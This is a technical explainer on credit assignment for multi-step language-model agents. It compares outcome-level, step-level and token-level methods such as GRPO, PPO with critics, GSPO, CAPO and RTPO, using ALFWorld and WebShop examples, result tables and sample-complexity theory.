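# Credit assignment for multi-step language-model agents: rewarding outcomes, steps and skills

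## What is credit assignment in a language-model agent?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions caused a later reward. It is a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward instead of by copying examples. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its good or bad effects, and note that behavioural scientists call it the distal reward problem.

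A language-model agent is a language model whose output includes commands that run in an outside environment, such as a website, a programming tool or a simulated house. Such an agent may take fifty actions before it receives any signal of whether it succeeded. Training must then use a single number to make each of those actions more or less likely, which requires a rule for dividing the credit among them.

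### The loop, and a cup

Most of these agents run in a loop like the one *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes. The environment supplies a text observation, the model writes some reasoning and then an action, and the environment executes the action and returns a new observation. The reasoning is added to the context, the text the model reads before it writes again, but does not change the environment. A step (many papers say "turn") is everything the model writes between two observations. A run (also called a "trajectory", "episode" or "rollout") is one complete attempt at a task.

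Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate *HiPER* with the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet" from ALFWorld, a simulated house that an agent explores by typing commands. Here is an imagined attempt at that task, with ALFWorld-style commands and shortened replies.

| Step | Command | What comes back | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | a plate and a spoon | find |
| 2 | go to drawer 1 | the drawer is closed | find |
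| 3 | open drawer 1 | the drawer is empty | find |
| 4 | go to diningtable 2 | a cup, among other things | find |
| 5 | take cup 2 from diningtable 2 | the cup is in hand | find |
| 6 | go to sinkbasin 1 | an egg and a spatula | clean |
| 7 | clean cup 2 with sinkbasin 1 | the cup is clean | clean |
| 8 | go to cabinet 1 | the cabinet is closed | place |
| 9 | open cabinet 1 | the cabinet is empty | place |
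| 10 | put cup 2 in cabinet 1 | task complete, reward 1 | place |

The model writes much more than the command at each step. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to reason about the situation before picking an action, all within 512 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). The prompt's history includes only the last two observations and actions, so by step 7 the agent can no longer read what was in the drawer.

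A run contains steps, and each step contains tokens. The last column of the table adds a level between steps and runs called the skill, a stretch of several steps that serves one intermediate goal. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, also nests tokens in steps and steps in runs, but its extra level, the segment, is inside a single step. Granularity is the size of the unit that receives its own reward, credit or update.

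Skills differ from the other levels in one awkward way. The software fixes where a token, a step or a run begins and ends, but nothing fixes where a skill does. When Peng and colleagues inspected successful runs of trained agents, they saw coherent stretches of action with occasional switches between them, and they cut the cup task into three: find, clean, place. The scripted expert that comes with ALFWorld cuts a very similar task, heating an object and putting it away, into six. Both divisions are reasonable. (Older reinforcement learning calls such stretches "options", and agent papers often call their aims "subgoals".)

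### ALFWorld and WebShop

Much of the evidence on credit assignment for agents comes from two test beds.

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *ALFWorld* by pairing a household robot simulator with a text version of the same rooms, so that an agent could learn in text before moving to images and motor commands. Language-model agents generally use only the text version. There are six types of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two there, examining something under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The training set has 3,553 tasks, including 650 clean-and-place tasks like the one with the cup. Another 140 test tasks use rooms seen in training, and 134 use new rooms. When a command fails or changes nothing, the agent receives the reply "Nothing happens", which Shridhar and colleagues say gives it no useful feedback. In their training set-up,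 a run ends after 50 steps even if the agent has not finished.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 written instructions, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers that cope with rain, have soft soles and cost under 90 dollars. The agent can type a search or click a button, and the run ends when it buys something. The reward, between 0 and 1, is the share of the required attributes, options and price limit that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that drops if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker request has four requirements (waterproof, soft sole, colour, price), so a pair that meets all but the colour earns 0.75. A run counts as a success only if the reward is 1. The best of the original models succeeded on 29% of instructions and human experts on about 60%.

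Researchers who train on these test beds often simplify the reward. Feng and colleagues give 10 for success and 0 for failure on both, which discards WebShop's partial marks, and subtract 0.1 for each invalid action. Apart from that penalty, they use a final reward, a single score given at the end of the run. Training with only a final reward is called outcome-only training. The alternative is to add step rewards, which score individual steps during the run. These may come from hand-written rules or from a process reward model, a second model that has learned to judge intermediate steps.

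### How long is a run?

GRPO, the method that most of this work starts from, was developed for mathematics, where the model writes a single answer and a checker marks it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes that setting as a one-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt and the episode ends after its response. An agent takes many steps, the environment changes between them, and the agent observes only part of it. For example, an agent looking for a cup may not know which drawer it is in.

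Zhang's survey reports that one generation in mathematical reasoning takes from about 500 tokens for school problems to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems, while an agent's run has 10 to 100 or more steps and routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering set-up, runs averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens.

ALFWorld is small by that standard. Feng and colleagues say a full 50-step run takes a little over 20,000 tokens, about as many as a solution to one hard competition maths problem. This suggests that token count is only part of the difficulty. The model writes a maths solution without interruption, but in an ALFWorld household task it makes up to fifty separate decisions, and after each one the environment may return something the model couldn't have predicted.

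### From a reward to an update

Policy-gradient methods turn rewards into changes in the model. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Training lets the policy attempt a task, looks at how the attempt went, and shifts the model's parameters so that actions that went well become more probable and actions that went badly less so. In symbols, the direction of the shift is

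g = E [ Σₜ Ψₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the agent took, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave that action. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that would make the action more probable, and E is an average over many runs. Credit assignment is the choice of Ψₜ, the number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the action's probability.

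Schulman and colleagues list several ways to assign credit to each action. The crudest gives every action the total reward of the run. A standard improvement counts only the reward that came after the action, since an action can't affect the past. This makes no difference for agents rewarded only at the end of a run, because all of the reward comes after every action.

A better candidate is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than was to be expected from that situation:

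A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the agent can expect from situation s if it carries on as usual, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. Suppose an agent at the dining table with the cup in hand succeeds 60% of the time, and 70% of the time if it first walks to the sink. With a reward of 1 for success, walking to the sink has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage for Ψₜ gives almost the least noisy update possible. The true advantage is unknown, so training has to estimate it. GRPO and critics are two ways to do this.

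### GRPO: compare whole runs

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model to solve mathematical problems. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of attempt i then receives this same number.

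If one of four runs at the cup task succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful run gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed run gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. These four values add up to zero, as they always do in GRPO, so the method can only score runs relative to others in the same group.

If all four runs fail or all four succeed, their rewards give no basis for preferring one run to another. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the update for a task equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a contrast between the successful and failed attempts. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when half the attempts succeed, and it is zero when all succeed or all fail. If the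 model succeeds at a task with probability p, all G attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

This matters early in training. Feng and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on groups of eight runs. Before training, it solved 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks. If every task had that success rate, all eight runs would have the same outcome in about 72% of groups, and that outcome would nearly always be failure. With a plain 0-or-1 reward, those runs would contribute nothing to training.

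GRPO also uses a safeguard from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both methods compute the policy ratio, which is the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Once the ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. This limits how much one lucky or unlucky batch can change the model, but it doesn't determine which step deserved the credit.

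### Critics and GAE: predict along the way

PPO usually gets its advantages from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the expected final reward from a given situation. The basic quantity is the change in that prediction from one moment to the next:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is any reward that arrives at that moment and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. If the outlook brightens after an action, δₜ is positive and the action gets credit at once, long before the run ends.

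The weak point is that V is only the critic's guess. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, lets the trainer decide how far to rely on it:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the immediate change in the prediction counts, so the estimate varies little but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the (discounted) reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction at the start. An inaccurate critic then no longer biases the update, but chance events in the rest of the run affect the estimate. Values in between trade bias against variance. Schulman and colleagues worked with simulated walking robots. PPO for language models usually applies the same formula to tokens instead of steps.

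A critic also takes a lot of memory and computation because, according to *DeepSeekMath*, it is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO doesn't use a critic, and this saving was a large part of its appeal.

### Nine good steps and one fatal one

Suppose the environment stops a run after ten steps, exactly as many as the run in the table needed. A second run is identical through step 5, where the agent picks up the cup. At step 6, the agent tries to clean the cup while still at the dining table, and nothing happens. It then walks to the sink, cleans the cup, walks to the cabinet and opens it, but the run ends with the clean cup still in its hand. The run failed because of step 6, although the other nine steps were sensible.

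Suppose this run is one of the three failures in the group of four. GRPO gives all ten steps an advantage of −0.58, so finding the cup, washing it and opening the cabinet all become less likely, by the same factor as the mistake. The problem is worse in longer runs. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at step 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Successful runs also reward steps that didn't help. Every step of the run in the table gets an advantage of +1.73, including the detour to an empty drawer.

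GRPO can still learn from such runs because updates add up across the group. The first five steps are identical in the successful run and in this failed one, so they receive both +1.73 and −0.58, a net of about +1.15. The premature attempt to clean occurs only in the failed run, so it receives only −0.58. These sums leave out the original formula's division by the length of each output. Comparing whole runs is enough here to reinforce the good steps and discourage the bad one, without evaluating any step individually.

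But that depended on luck in the sampling. If the successful run had found a different cup on the countertop straight away, nothing would have offset the penalty on the trip to the dining table, and a good way of doing the task would have become less likely. Over enough runs, such errors average out. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean introduces no systematic error, although dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight easy and hard tasks receive. The remaining noise grows with the length of the run because, according to Schulman and colleagues, the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it.

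An accurate critic would lead to different credit for the same run. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance of success when the cup comes into view, 60% when the agent has it in hand, and 5% after the wasted step, because too few steps remain. These predictions are invented, but the advantages below are what GAE would compute from them. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, picking up the cup gets +0.1 even though the run failed, the wasted step gets −0.55, and the four steps after it get −0.05 in total. With λ = 1, the two steps are harder to tell apart, because picking up the cup gets −0.5, since the run failed, and the wasted step gets −0.6.

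Whether a real critic comes anywhere near this is another matter. It has to learn its predictions from the same final rewards, and *DeepSeekMath* warns that when only the last token carries a reward, a critic that is accurate at every token may be hard to train. The experiments by Feng and colleagues bear on the point, since they trained the same models with both methods:

| Success rate | PPO with a critic | GRPO |
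|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 72.8% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% | 56.8% |
| WebShop, 7 billion parameters | 68.7% | 66.1% |

With the smaller model, the critic did clearly worse on ALFWorld and somewhat worse on WebShop than the method that gives useful and wasted steps the same credit, even though a critic can in principle tell them apart. With the larger model, the critic did slightly better on both, but by less than the spread between repeated training runs. Feng and colleagues used the same settings for every method and list the extra tuning that PPO needs as a drawback, so a more carefully tuned critic might have done better.

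## Why should the unit of credit match the unit of decision?

GRPO gives one number to a whole run, while PPO's critic usually makes a new prediction at every token. An agent's decision typically spans several tokens but only part of a run. In ALFWorld, for example, the simulated house responds only once the model has finished writing a command such as "go to sinkbasin 1". *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "granularity mismatch" for training by the token when the agent decides by the step.

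Three quantities can fail to match the agent's decisions, and one is the reward. If the reward arrives once per run, a single score covers ten or even fifty decisions. The environment often provides no more frequent reward, so this mismatch is part of the task.

The advantage need not share the reward's unit. It is coarser than the agent's decisions in GRPO and finer in token-by-token PPO.

GRPO scores the whole run, but it calculates and limits the policy ratio separately for each token. Suppose an update makes each of the 100 tokens in a step 1% more likely. Every token's ratio is 1.01, well within a margin of 0.2, so the limit doesn't apply, even though the whole step has become 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely. But if a single token becomes 30% more likely, it hits the limit while the rest of the step keeps changing.

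### One decisive step in ten

A small example illustrates the effect of a mismatched advantage. An agent takes ten steps, and at each one it is equally likely to choose either of two commands. Only the choice at step 6 affects the outcome, and the run succeeds if the agent chooses the first command there. Half of all runs succeed, so GRPO's formula gives a successful run an advantage of +1 and a failed run an advantage of −1.

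For simplicity, let each step have one adjustable parameter, with ∇ log π equal to +½ for the first command and −½ for the second. At step 6, a run that chose the first command pushes the parameter by (+1)(+½) = +½, and a run that chose the second pushes it by (−1)(−½), which is also +½. At step 3, the command doesn't affect the result, so half of the runs push the parameter up by ½ and half push it down by ½. These pushes average to zero, but each is as large as the useful push at step 6.

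The update from one run therefore has a squared length of 10 × ¼ = 2.5, and 2.25 of that, or nine tenths, is noise from steps that did not affect the outcome. Averaging over N runs leaves the signal at ½ and shrinks the noise to 1.5/√N, so it takes nine runs to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. With one decisive step in fifty, it takes 49. A method that gave the other steps an advantage of zero would need only one run in either case. The difference is smaller in real tasks, where several steps usually matter a little, and researchers use theorems on sample complexity to study how much of it remains in general.

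The average update is correct all the same. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the credit that a step inherits from its run into three parts:

R − μ = [R − Q(s, a)] + A(s, a) + [V(s) − μ]

Here R is the run's reward and μ is the average reward over all runs. The first bracket is luck after the step, A(s, a) is the step's own advantage, and the last bracket is the head start the agent had before the step.

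In the failed cup run, picking up the cup raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%, so the credit for that step should be +0.1. If a quarter of all runs succeed, the step is instead credited with −0.25 = −0.6 (later luck) + 0.1 (the step) + 0.25 (the head start). Li, Cao and colleagues warn that such reversals lead to wrong updates, which is true of a single run. But later luck and the head start both vanish from the average update. Later luck averages to zero for any given situation and command, and the head start is the same whichever command the agent then picks, so it can't favour one over another.

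Matching credit to decisions therefore mainly reduces noise, which should make learning faster or steadier. The goal is still the final reward. If the step-level credit comes from a critic, though, it includes the critic's errors. Clipping, the limit on the policy ratio, is a further complication because it changes the average update as well as the noise.

### Why not give every token its own credit?

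Even if smaller units of credit reduce noise, a token can be too small a unit, because most tokens aren't separate decisions and real critics are far from perfect. For example, once the model has written "go to sink", the rest of "sinkbasin 1" follows almost automatically. Token-level credit would do no harm with a perfect critic, which would credit the word where the possible commands diverge and give the other tokens almost nothing.

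Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that the token is also an awkward unit for a critic to learn from. The text the critic evaluates grows by one token at a time within a response, then by a whole block when the environment replies. They suggest that when a critic is trained on this mixture, its estimates drift towards an average of the two cases and become less accurate for both.

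Discounting causes a more tangible problem. The factor γ applies once per unit of time, so its effect depends on what counts as a unit. In the WebShop experiments by Wang and colleagues, a run had between four and five steps and about 240 tokens when the critic worked by the token. With γ = 0.95, four steps of delay leave 81% of the reward, and 240 tokens of delay leave about five millionths of it. They trained the same model with both units:

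| WebShop score | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage computed over tokens | 73.7 | 71.9 | 63.0 |
| Advantage computed over steps | 74.8 | 78.1 | 73.5 |

Without discounting, step-level and token-level credit are only about a point apart. Step-level credit leads mostly because a mild discount helps it and hurts token-level credit. Li, Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern from their own tuning. Their step-level version worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, but token-level PPO needed both fixed at 1 because any reduction made training diverge.

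### Coarsening the update to fit the reward

One way to restore a match is to leave the reward alone and make the update as coarse as the reward. Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, did this in 2025 with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which it used to train its Qwen3 models. GSPO keeps GRPO's advantage but replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

s(θ) = [ π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ]^(1/|y|)

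Here x is the prompt, y is the response and |y| is its length in tokens. The exponent turns the product of the token ratios into their geometric mean, which keeps the ratios for long and short responses on a similar scale. A single clipping decision then applies to the entire response.

The ratio corrects for the data having come from an older version of the model, but this correction works only on average over many samples. GRPO has one sample at each token position, so its token ratios can't make the correction, according to newfacade's *GSPO*, a set of notes on the GSPO paper. It follows that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds a practical objection, that token ratios are often numerically unstable. The sampling argument also applies to GSPO to some extent, since it has only a handful of responses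 per prompt. GSPO's geometric mean is also no longer the exact correction.

The Qwen team compared GSPO with GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Such a model processes each token with only some parts of its network, called experts. After an update, different experts may process the same text, which makes the token ratios change sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that stored the old choice of experts and reused it. GSPO didn't need the workaround, and it did better on one mathematics benchmark and two programming benchmarks with the same training compute. It also clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy, although part of the gap arises because GSPO clips all the tokens in a response together.

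A solution to a maths problem is effectively one decision, so in that setting GSPO uses the same unit for the reward, the update and the decision. An agent's run usually contains many decisions, so if the whole run is the unit, the update matches the reward but neither matches the individual decisions. As *HISPO* (2026) notes, GSPO applies the same correction factor to every token and doesn't distinguish intermediate segments.

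*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. If the run's overall ratio leaves the permitted range, clipping discards all of its tokens, including those whose probabilities have barely moved. The overall ratio can also stay within the range even though the probabilities in one stretch of the run have shifted a lot. For example, if the 20 tokens of one command each have a ratio of 1.5 and the other 980 tokens in the run each have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is only 1.008.

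### Making the step the unit

The alternative is to compute the advantage, and sometimes the ratio as well, for each step. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) did this early, with models that are very small by today's standards. It trains a critic and a language model in parallel. The critic learns the value of whole steps by comparing its prediction before a step with any reward received plus its prediction afterwards. When the language model writes a step, the critic estimates that step's advantage, and every token in the step receives that number. Only the critic needs data from the environment, and it can learn from old runs as well as new ones.

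Zhou and colleagues support this design with a theorem. Their worst-case bound on the error in the estimated advantages is γ√L times as large when the critic works token by token, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a step. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual gap in error may be much smaller.

ArCHer's best-known experiment used Twenty Questions, in which the agent loses a point for each question until it guesses a hidden word. With GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17. ArCHer reached the same score with fewer than 1,000. On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer beat the much larger GPT-3.5, which used prompting alone.

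The hundredfold saving doesn't show how much assigning credit by step helps, because ArCHer also reused data that PPO discarded after each update, which Zhou and colleagues give as the reason for PPO's poor performance. They also tried CHAI, an older method that has a step-level critic but uses it only to choose among five candidate replies from a frozen model. CHAI improved faster at first but often ended up worse. This suggests that a step-level critic isn't enough if the model that writes the steps can't learn from it.

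*Turn-PPO* comes closer to isolating the unit. Li, Zhou and colleagues took ordinary PPO and moved the critic, the advantage and the clipping from the token to the step, at the same computational cost. They tested it on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't always undo a bad push. The models came from the Qwen family, and the figures are average rewards:

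| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Assigning credit by step instead of by token helped in all five settings, by 19% and 29% on Sokoban but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. Most of the protection against crashes came from having a critic, since token-level PPO didn't crash either. But the critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the model's, and even slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

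Li, Zhou and colleagues changed the advantage and the clipping together, so their results don't show which change helped. Their step-level version clipped far more often than the token-level one, and they think the extra clipping made training smoother by blocking updates to any response whose probability had shifted too far.

### How long is a step?

*CAPO* also has a step-level critic, but its main novelty concerns the policy ratio. Steps differ in length, and the obvious step-level ratios treat long and short steps differently. If the logarithms of the token ratios behave roughly like independent random errors, their sum over L tokens has a typical size proportional to √L. The plain product of the ratios, which *Turn-PPO* uses, therefore leaves the permitted range more often in long steps. GSPO's geometric mean has the opposite fault, because averaging the logarithms shrinks the errors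 and long steps rarely reach the limit.

CAPO divides by √L instead:

w = exp( m + Σᵢ (zᵢ − m) / √L )

where m is the average of z over all tokens in the batch. Subtracting m and adding it back stops the average itself from growing with length. Under the independence assumption, a long step and a short one now have the same chance of reaching the limit. The assumption held up fairly well. In training on WebShop, the variance of the sums grew roughly as L^0.9, where independence would give L.

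Wang and colleagues compared CAPO with earlier methods on several tasks. These success rates are for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs, with ALFWorld tested in familiar rooms. GiGPO, from Feng and colleagues' *Group-in-Group* paper, gets step-level credit without a critic by comparing actions taken from the same situation.

| Method | Unit of advantage | Unit of ratio | ALFWorld | WebShop |
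|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | token | 76.4% | 46.0% |
| GRPO | run | token | 81.4% | 44.2% |
| GSPO | run | run | 79.3% | 48.8% |
| GiGPO | run and step | token | 88.6% | 50.0% |
| CAPO | step | step | 92.9% | 58.2% |

GSPO, which matches both quantities to the final reward, did about as well as GRPO, slightly worse on ALFWorld and slightly better on WebShop. The methods with step-level advantages did clearly better. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, CAPO beat GRPO by only about two points on ALFWorld (75.7% to 73.6%), but its lead on WebShop stayed wide (45.6% to 36.2%). CAPO took about 190 seconds per training iteration, compared with 195 for PPO.

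With the smaller model, token-level PPO again trailed GRPO on ALFWorld, but a step-level critic did better than both. At least part of the critic's weakness in Feng and colleagues' experiments therefore seems to come from assigning credit by token rather than from using a critic.

A further experiment kept the step-level advantage fixed and varied only the ratio. On ALFWorld, success was 84.3% with token ratios, 74.3% with the plain product, 89.3% with the geometric mean and 92.9% with CAPO's formula. The plain product did worst even though it is the exact ratio for a step. So matching the unit isn't enough; the size of the ratio also has to suit the clipping rule.

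That comparison depends heavily on the margin at which clipping starts. CAPO allows the ratio to move only 0.001 from 1. Widening the margin to 0.1 cut its ALFWorld success to 83.6%, about the same drop as when it went back to token ratios. *Turn-PPO* gets useful results from the plain product with a margin of 0.2, so the product's poor result in CAPO's test may be due more to the margin than to the formula.

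CAPO also leaves a lot of noise. Its experiments set λ = 1, so a step's advantage is the discounted final reward minus the critic's prediction just before the step. In the ten-step example, an accurate critic would predict a 50% chance of success until step 6 was taken, and the actual result after that. Ignoring discounting, steps 7 to 10 would correctly get an advantage of zero, but the other five idle steps, 1 to 5, would still get +0.5 or −0.5 at random. A lower λ would remove more of this noise but rely more on the critic.

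The step isn't the upper limit either. Peng and colleagues' HiPER, for example, adds credit for whole skills.

### What the model read when it decided

A step-level ratio compares two probabilities for the same decision, which makes sense only if the model had the same information both times. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that this often fails. During a run, the software may shorten or summarize a long history to save space. During training, it may then compute the probabilities again from the full history. The ratio becomes

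π_θ(a | full history) / π_old(a | shortened history)

and can differ from 1 before the model has learned anything. An agent that could no longer read about the empty drawer might sensibly open it again, while a trainer with the full history would find that command very unlikely.

The average token ratio between training and rollout, the stage in which the agent produces its runs, should start at 1. Under GRPO, it started at about 0.89 on mathematical tasks and 0.80 on tasks that required searching for facts. With a margin of 0.2, a ratio of 0.80 is already at the lower limit before the model has changed.

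RTPO stores the exact context that the model read at each step and trains on it, and it assigns credit to each step without a critic. It first completes a full run, then works backwards from the last step. At each step it restores the environment to that point, has the current model generate several new continuations to the end, and compares their rewards. The continuations all start from the same situation, so the comparison is fair. The policy ratio is still computed for each token. RTPO needs an environment that it can copy and restore, and it has to run many additional continuations.

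With an 8-billion-parameter model, RTPO averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks of mathematics and question answering, compared with 53.7 for GRPO. The paper's headline improvement of 21.5% comes from subtracting two gains measured against the untrained model; the actual difference is 8 points. A controlled test on four of the mathematics benchmarks suggests that giving the model its full history mattered more than the choice of credit-assignment method. Replacing shortened histories with full ones raised the average score of a rival method, SeeUPO, from about 49 to about 76, and RTPO's from about 53 to about 79. Both gains exceeded 25 points, while the two methods differed by only 3 to 5 points when given the same histories.

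### Most of a step is not action

Even when the step is the unit of credit, Zhang treats the question of which tokens within it mattered as a second level of the problem. The environment reads only the command. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts from four environments before training. Commands made up 2.6% to 15.3% of the output, and reasoning made up the rest. If every token counts equally, reasoning dominates the update.

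He and colleagues then looked for a sign of where the useful information lies. For each token, they computed an "energy" from a frozen copy of the model:

E = −log Σᵥ exp(fᵥ)

where fᵥ is the raw score that the model gives to each possible next token v. They read high energy as uncertainty. On Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model, the average energy of the command tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the final reward varied between runs at the same task. The energy of the reasoning tokens had almost no correlation with it. This identifies the tasks on which success is uncertain, but it doesn't establish that a particular command token caused success or failure.

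The remedy, ActFocus, keeps the advantage the same but changes how much each token counts. It gives reasoning tokens a reduced weight and command tokens a weight of at least 1, which rises with their energy. Compared with ordinary PPO, it raised the success rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 16.2% to 81.4% on small Sudoku puzzles. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 22.7% to 36.7% on WebShop under the strict measure of buying the right product. Most other gains in success were between 10 and 22 percentage points. On WebShop, the simplest part of the method, reducing the weight of reasoning tokens without using energy, raised success to 29.7%, about half of the full gain.

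The best weight for reasoning tokens was 0.1 on Sokoban and 0.3 on WebShop, and with a weight of zero WebShop training eventually collapsed. He and colleagues attribute the collapse to the continuing need to learn how to reword searches and compare products. A simpler reason may be that the model makes its decision in the reasoning, some sentences before the command. If the reasoning ends with "I should wash the cup at the sink", the command that follows is already close to 100% likely, so a policy-gradient update on it has little effect. Lowering the weight on reasoning therefore removes some real signal along with the noise, and the average update no longer points exactly towards a higher final reward.

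## How much harder is learning when only the final outcome is observed?

In the example with one decisive step out of ten, misplaced credit raised the number of runs needed from one to nine. That increase came from one particular method, and a better method might avoid it. Theorists therefore ask how many runs any method would need if it saw only the final reward, and how many it would need if it also saw a reward after each step. They call this number the sample complexity.

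Learning from the final reward alone takes either a modest multiple of the data needed with rewards at each step or exponentially more, depending on the assumptions. Below, H is the number of steps in a run and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. If the data needed grows polynomially, for example as H³, doubling H multiplies it by eight, whereas if it grows exponentially, as 2^H, each extra step doubles it.

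### One success in 1,000 runs

Suppose a policy completes a task once in 1,000 runs and trains with GRPO in groups of eight. The chance that a group contains any success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The other groups contain only failures, so GRPO learns nothing from them. On average, it takes 125 groups to produce one success.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this difficulty as coverage, the expected number of attempts before a model produces an optimal response. Lower coverage is better, and for this policy it is 1,000. Larger groups help only slowly, since a group needs 693 runs for an even chance of at least one success. A long series of failures is also hard to interpret. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a success rate of about 0.29%, nearly three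 times this policy's rate.

Rewarding intermediate stages can make learning much easier. Suppose the agent finds the cup in 10% of runs, cleans it in 10% of those, and puts it away in 10% of those. It then completes the task only once in 1,000 runs, but 57% of groups contain at least one run that finds the cup. With a reward for each stage, the agent could first learn to find the cup, then learn to clean it, starting from a 10% success rate.

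In experiments reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), learning from a sparse reward depended heavily on the starting model. A model that had already seen the correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

### Learning from a log of finished runs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, avoid the search for a first success by assuming that someone has already collected the data. The learner has a fixed log of runs, each with its total reward, and can't generate more. It fits a model that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards in each run add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It can then use any method designed for step rewards.

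Their theorem bounds the error in the estimated value of a policy by a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log|R| / n)

where n is the number of runs and |R| is the number of reward models under consideration. For a given accuracy, the data needed therefore grows at most as H³. C measures how well the log covers the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a situation and takes a particular command there, and how often the log contains the same pair.

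C concerns single decisions, which are much easier to cover than whole runs. For example, each run in a log might have 50 steps, with one of two commands chosen at random at each step, and the situation might record only the step number. Any particular sequence of commands then appears about once in 10¹⁵ runs, but each command at a given step appears in half of them, so C is only 2.

The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that each step reward depends only on the current situation and command, and that the true rewards are among the candidates. The situation must include everything that affects what happens next.

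A reward model can get a run's total right while overrating one step and underrating another, but such errors usually show up in other totals when runs pass through the same situations. Suppose the log contains two routes to the cup, each followed by two ways of cleaning it. If the model overrates only the first route, it has to underrate the cleaning to keep that route's totals correct. But the same cleaning also follows the second route, so the second route's totals would be wrong. To match all four totals, the model must make the same error on both routes. It may still shift a fixed amount of reward from cleaning the cup to finding it, but this doesn't change which route or cleaning method looks better. Errors in rare situations can go undetected, but the policy reaches those situations at most C times as often as the log does, which limits the damage.

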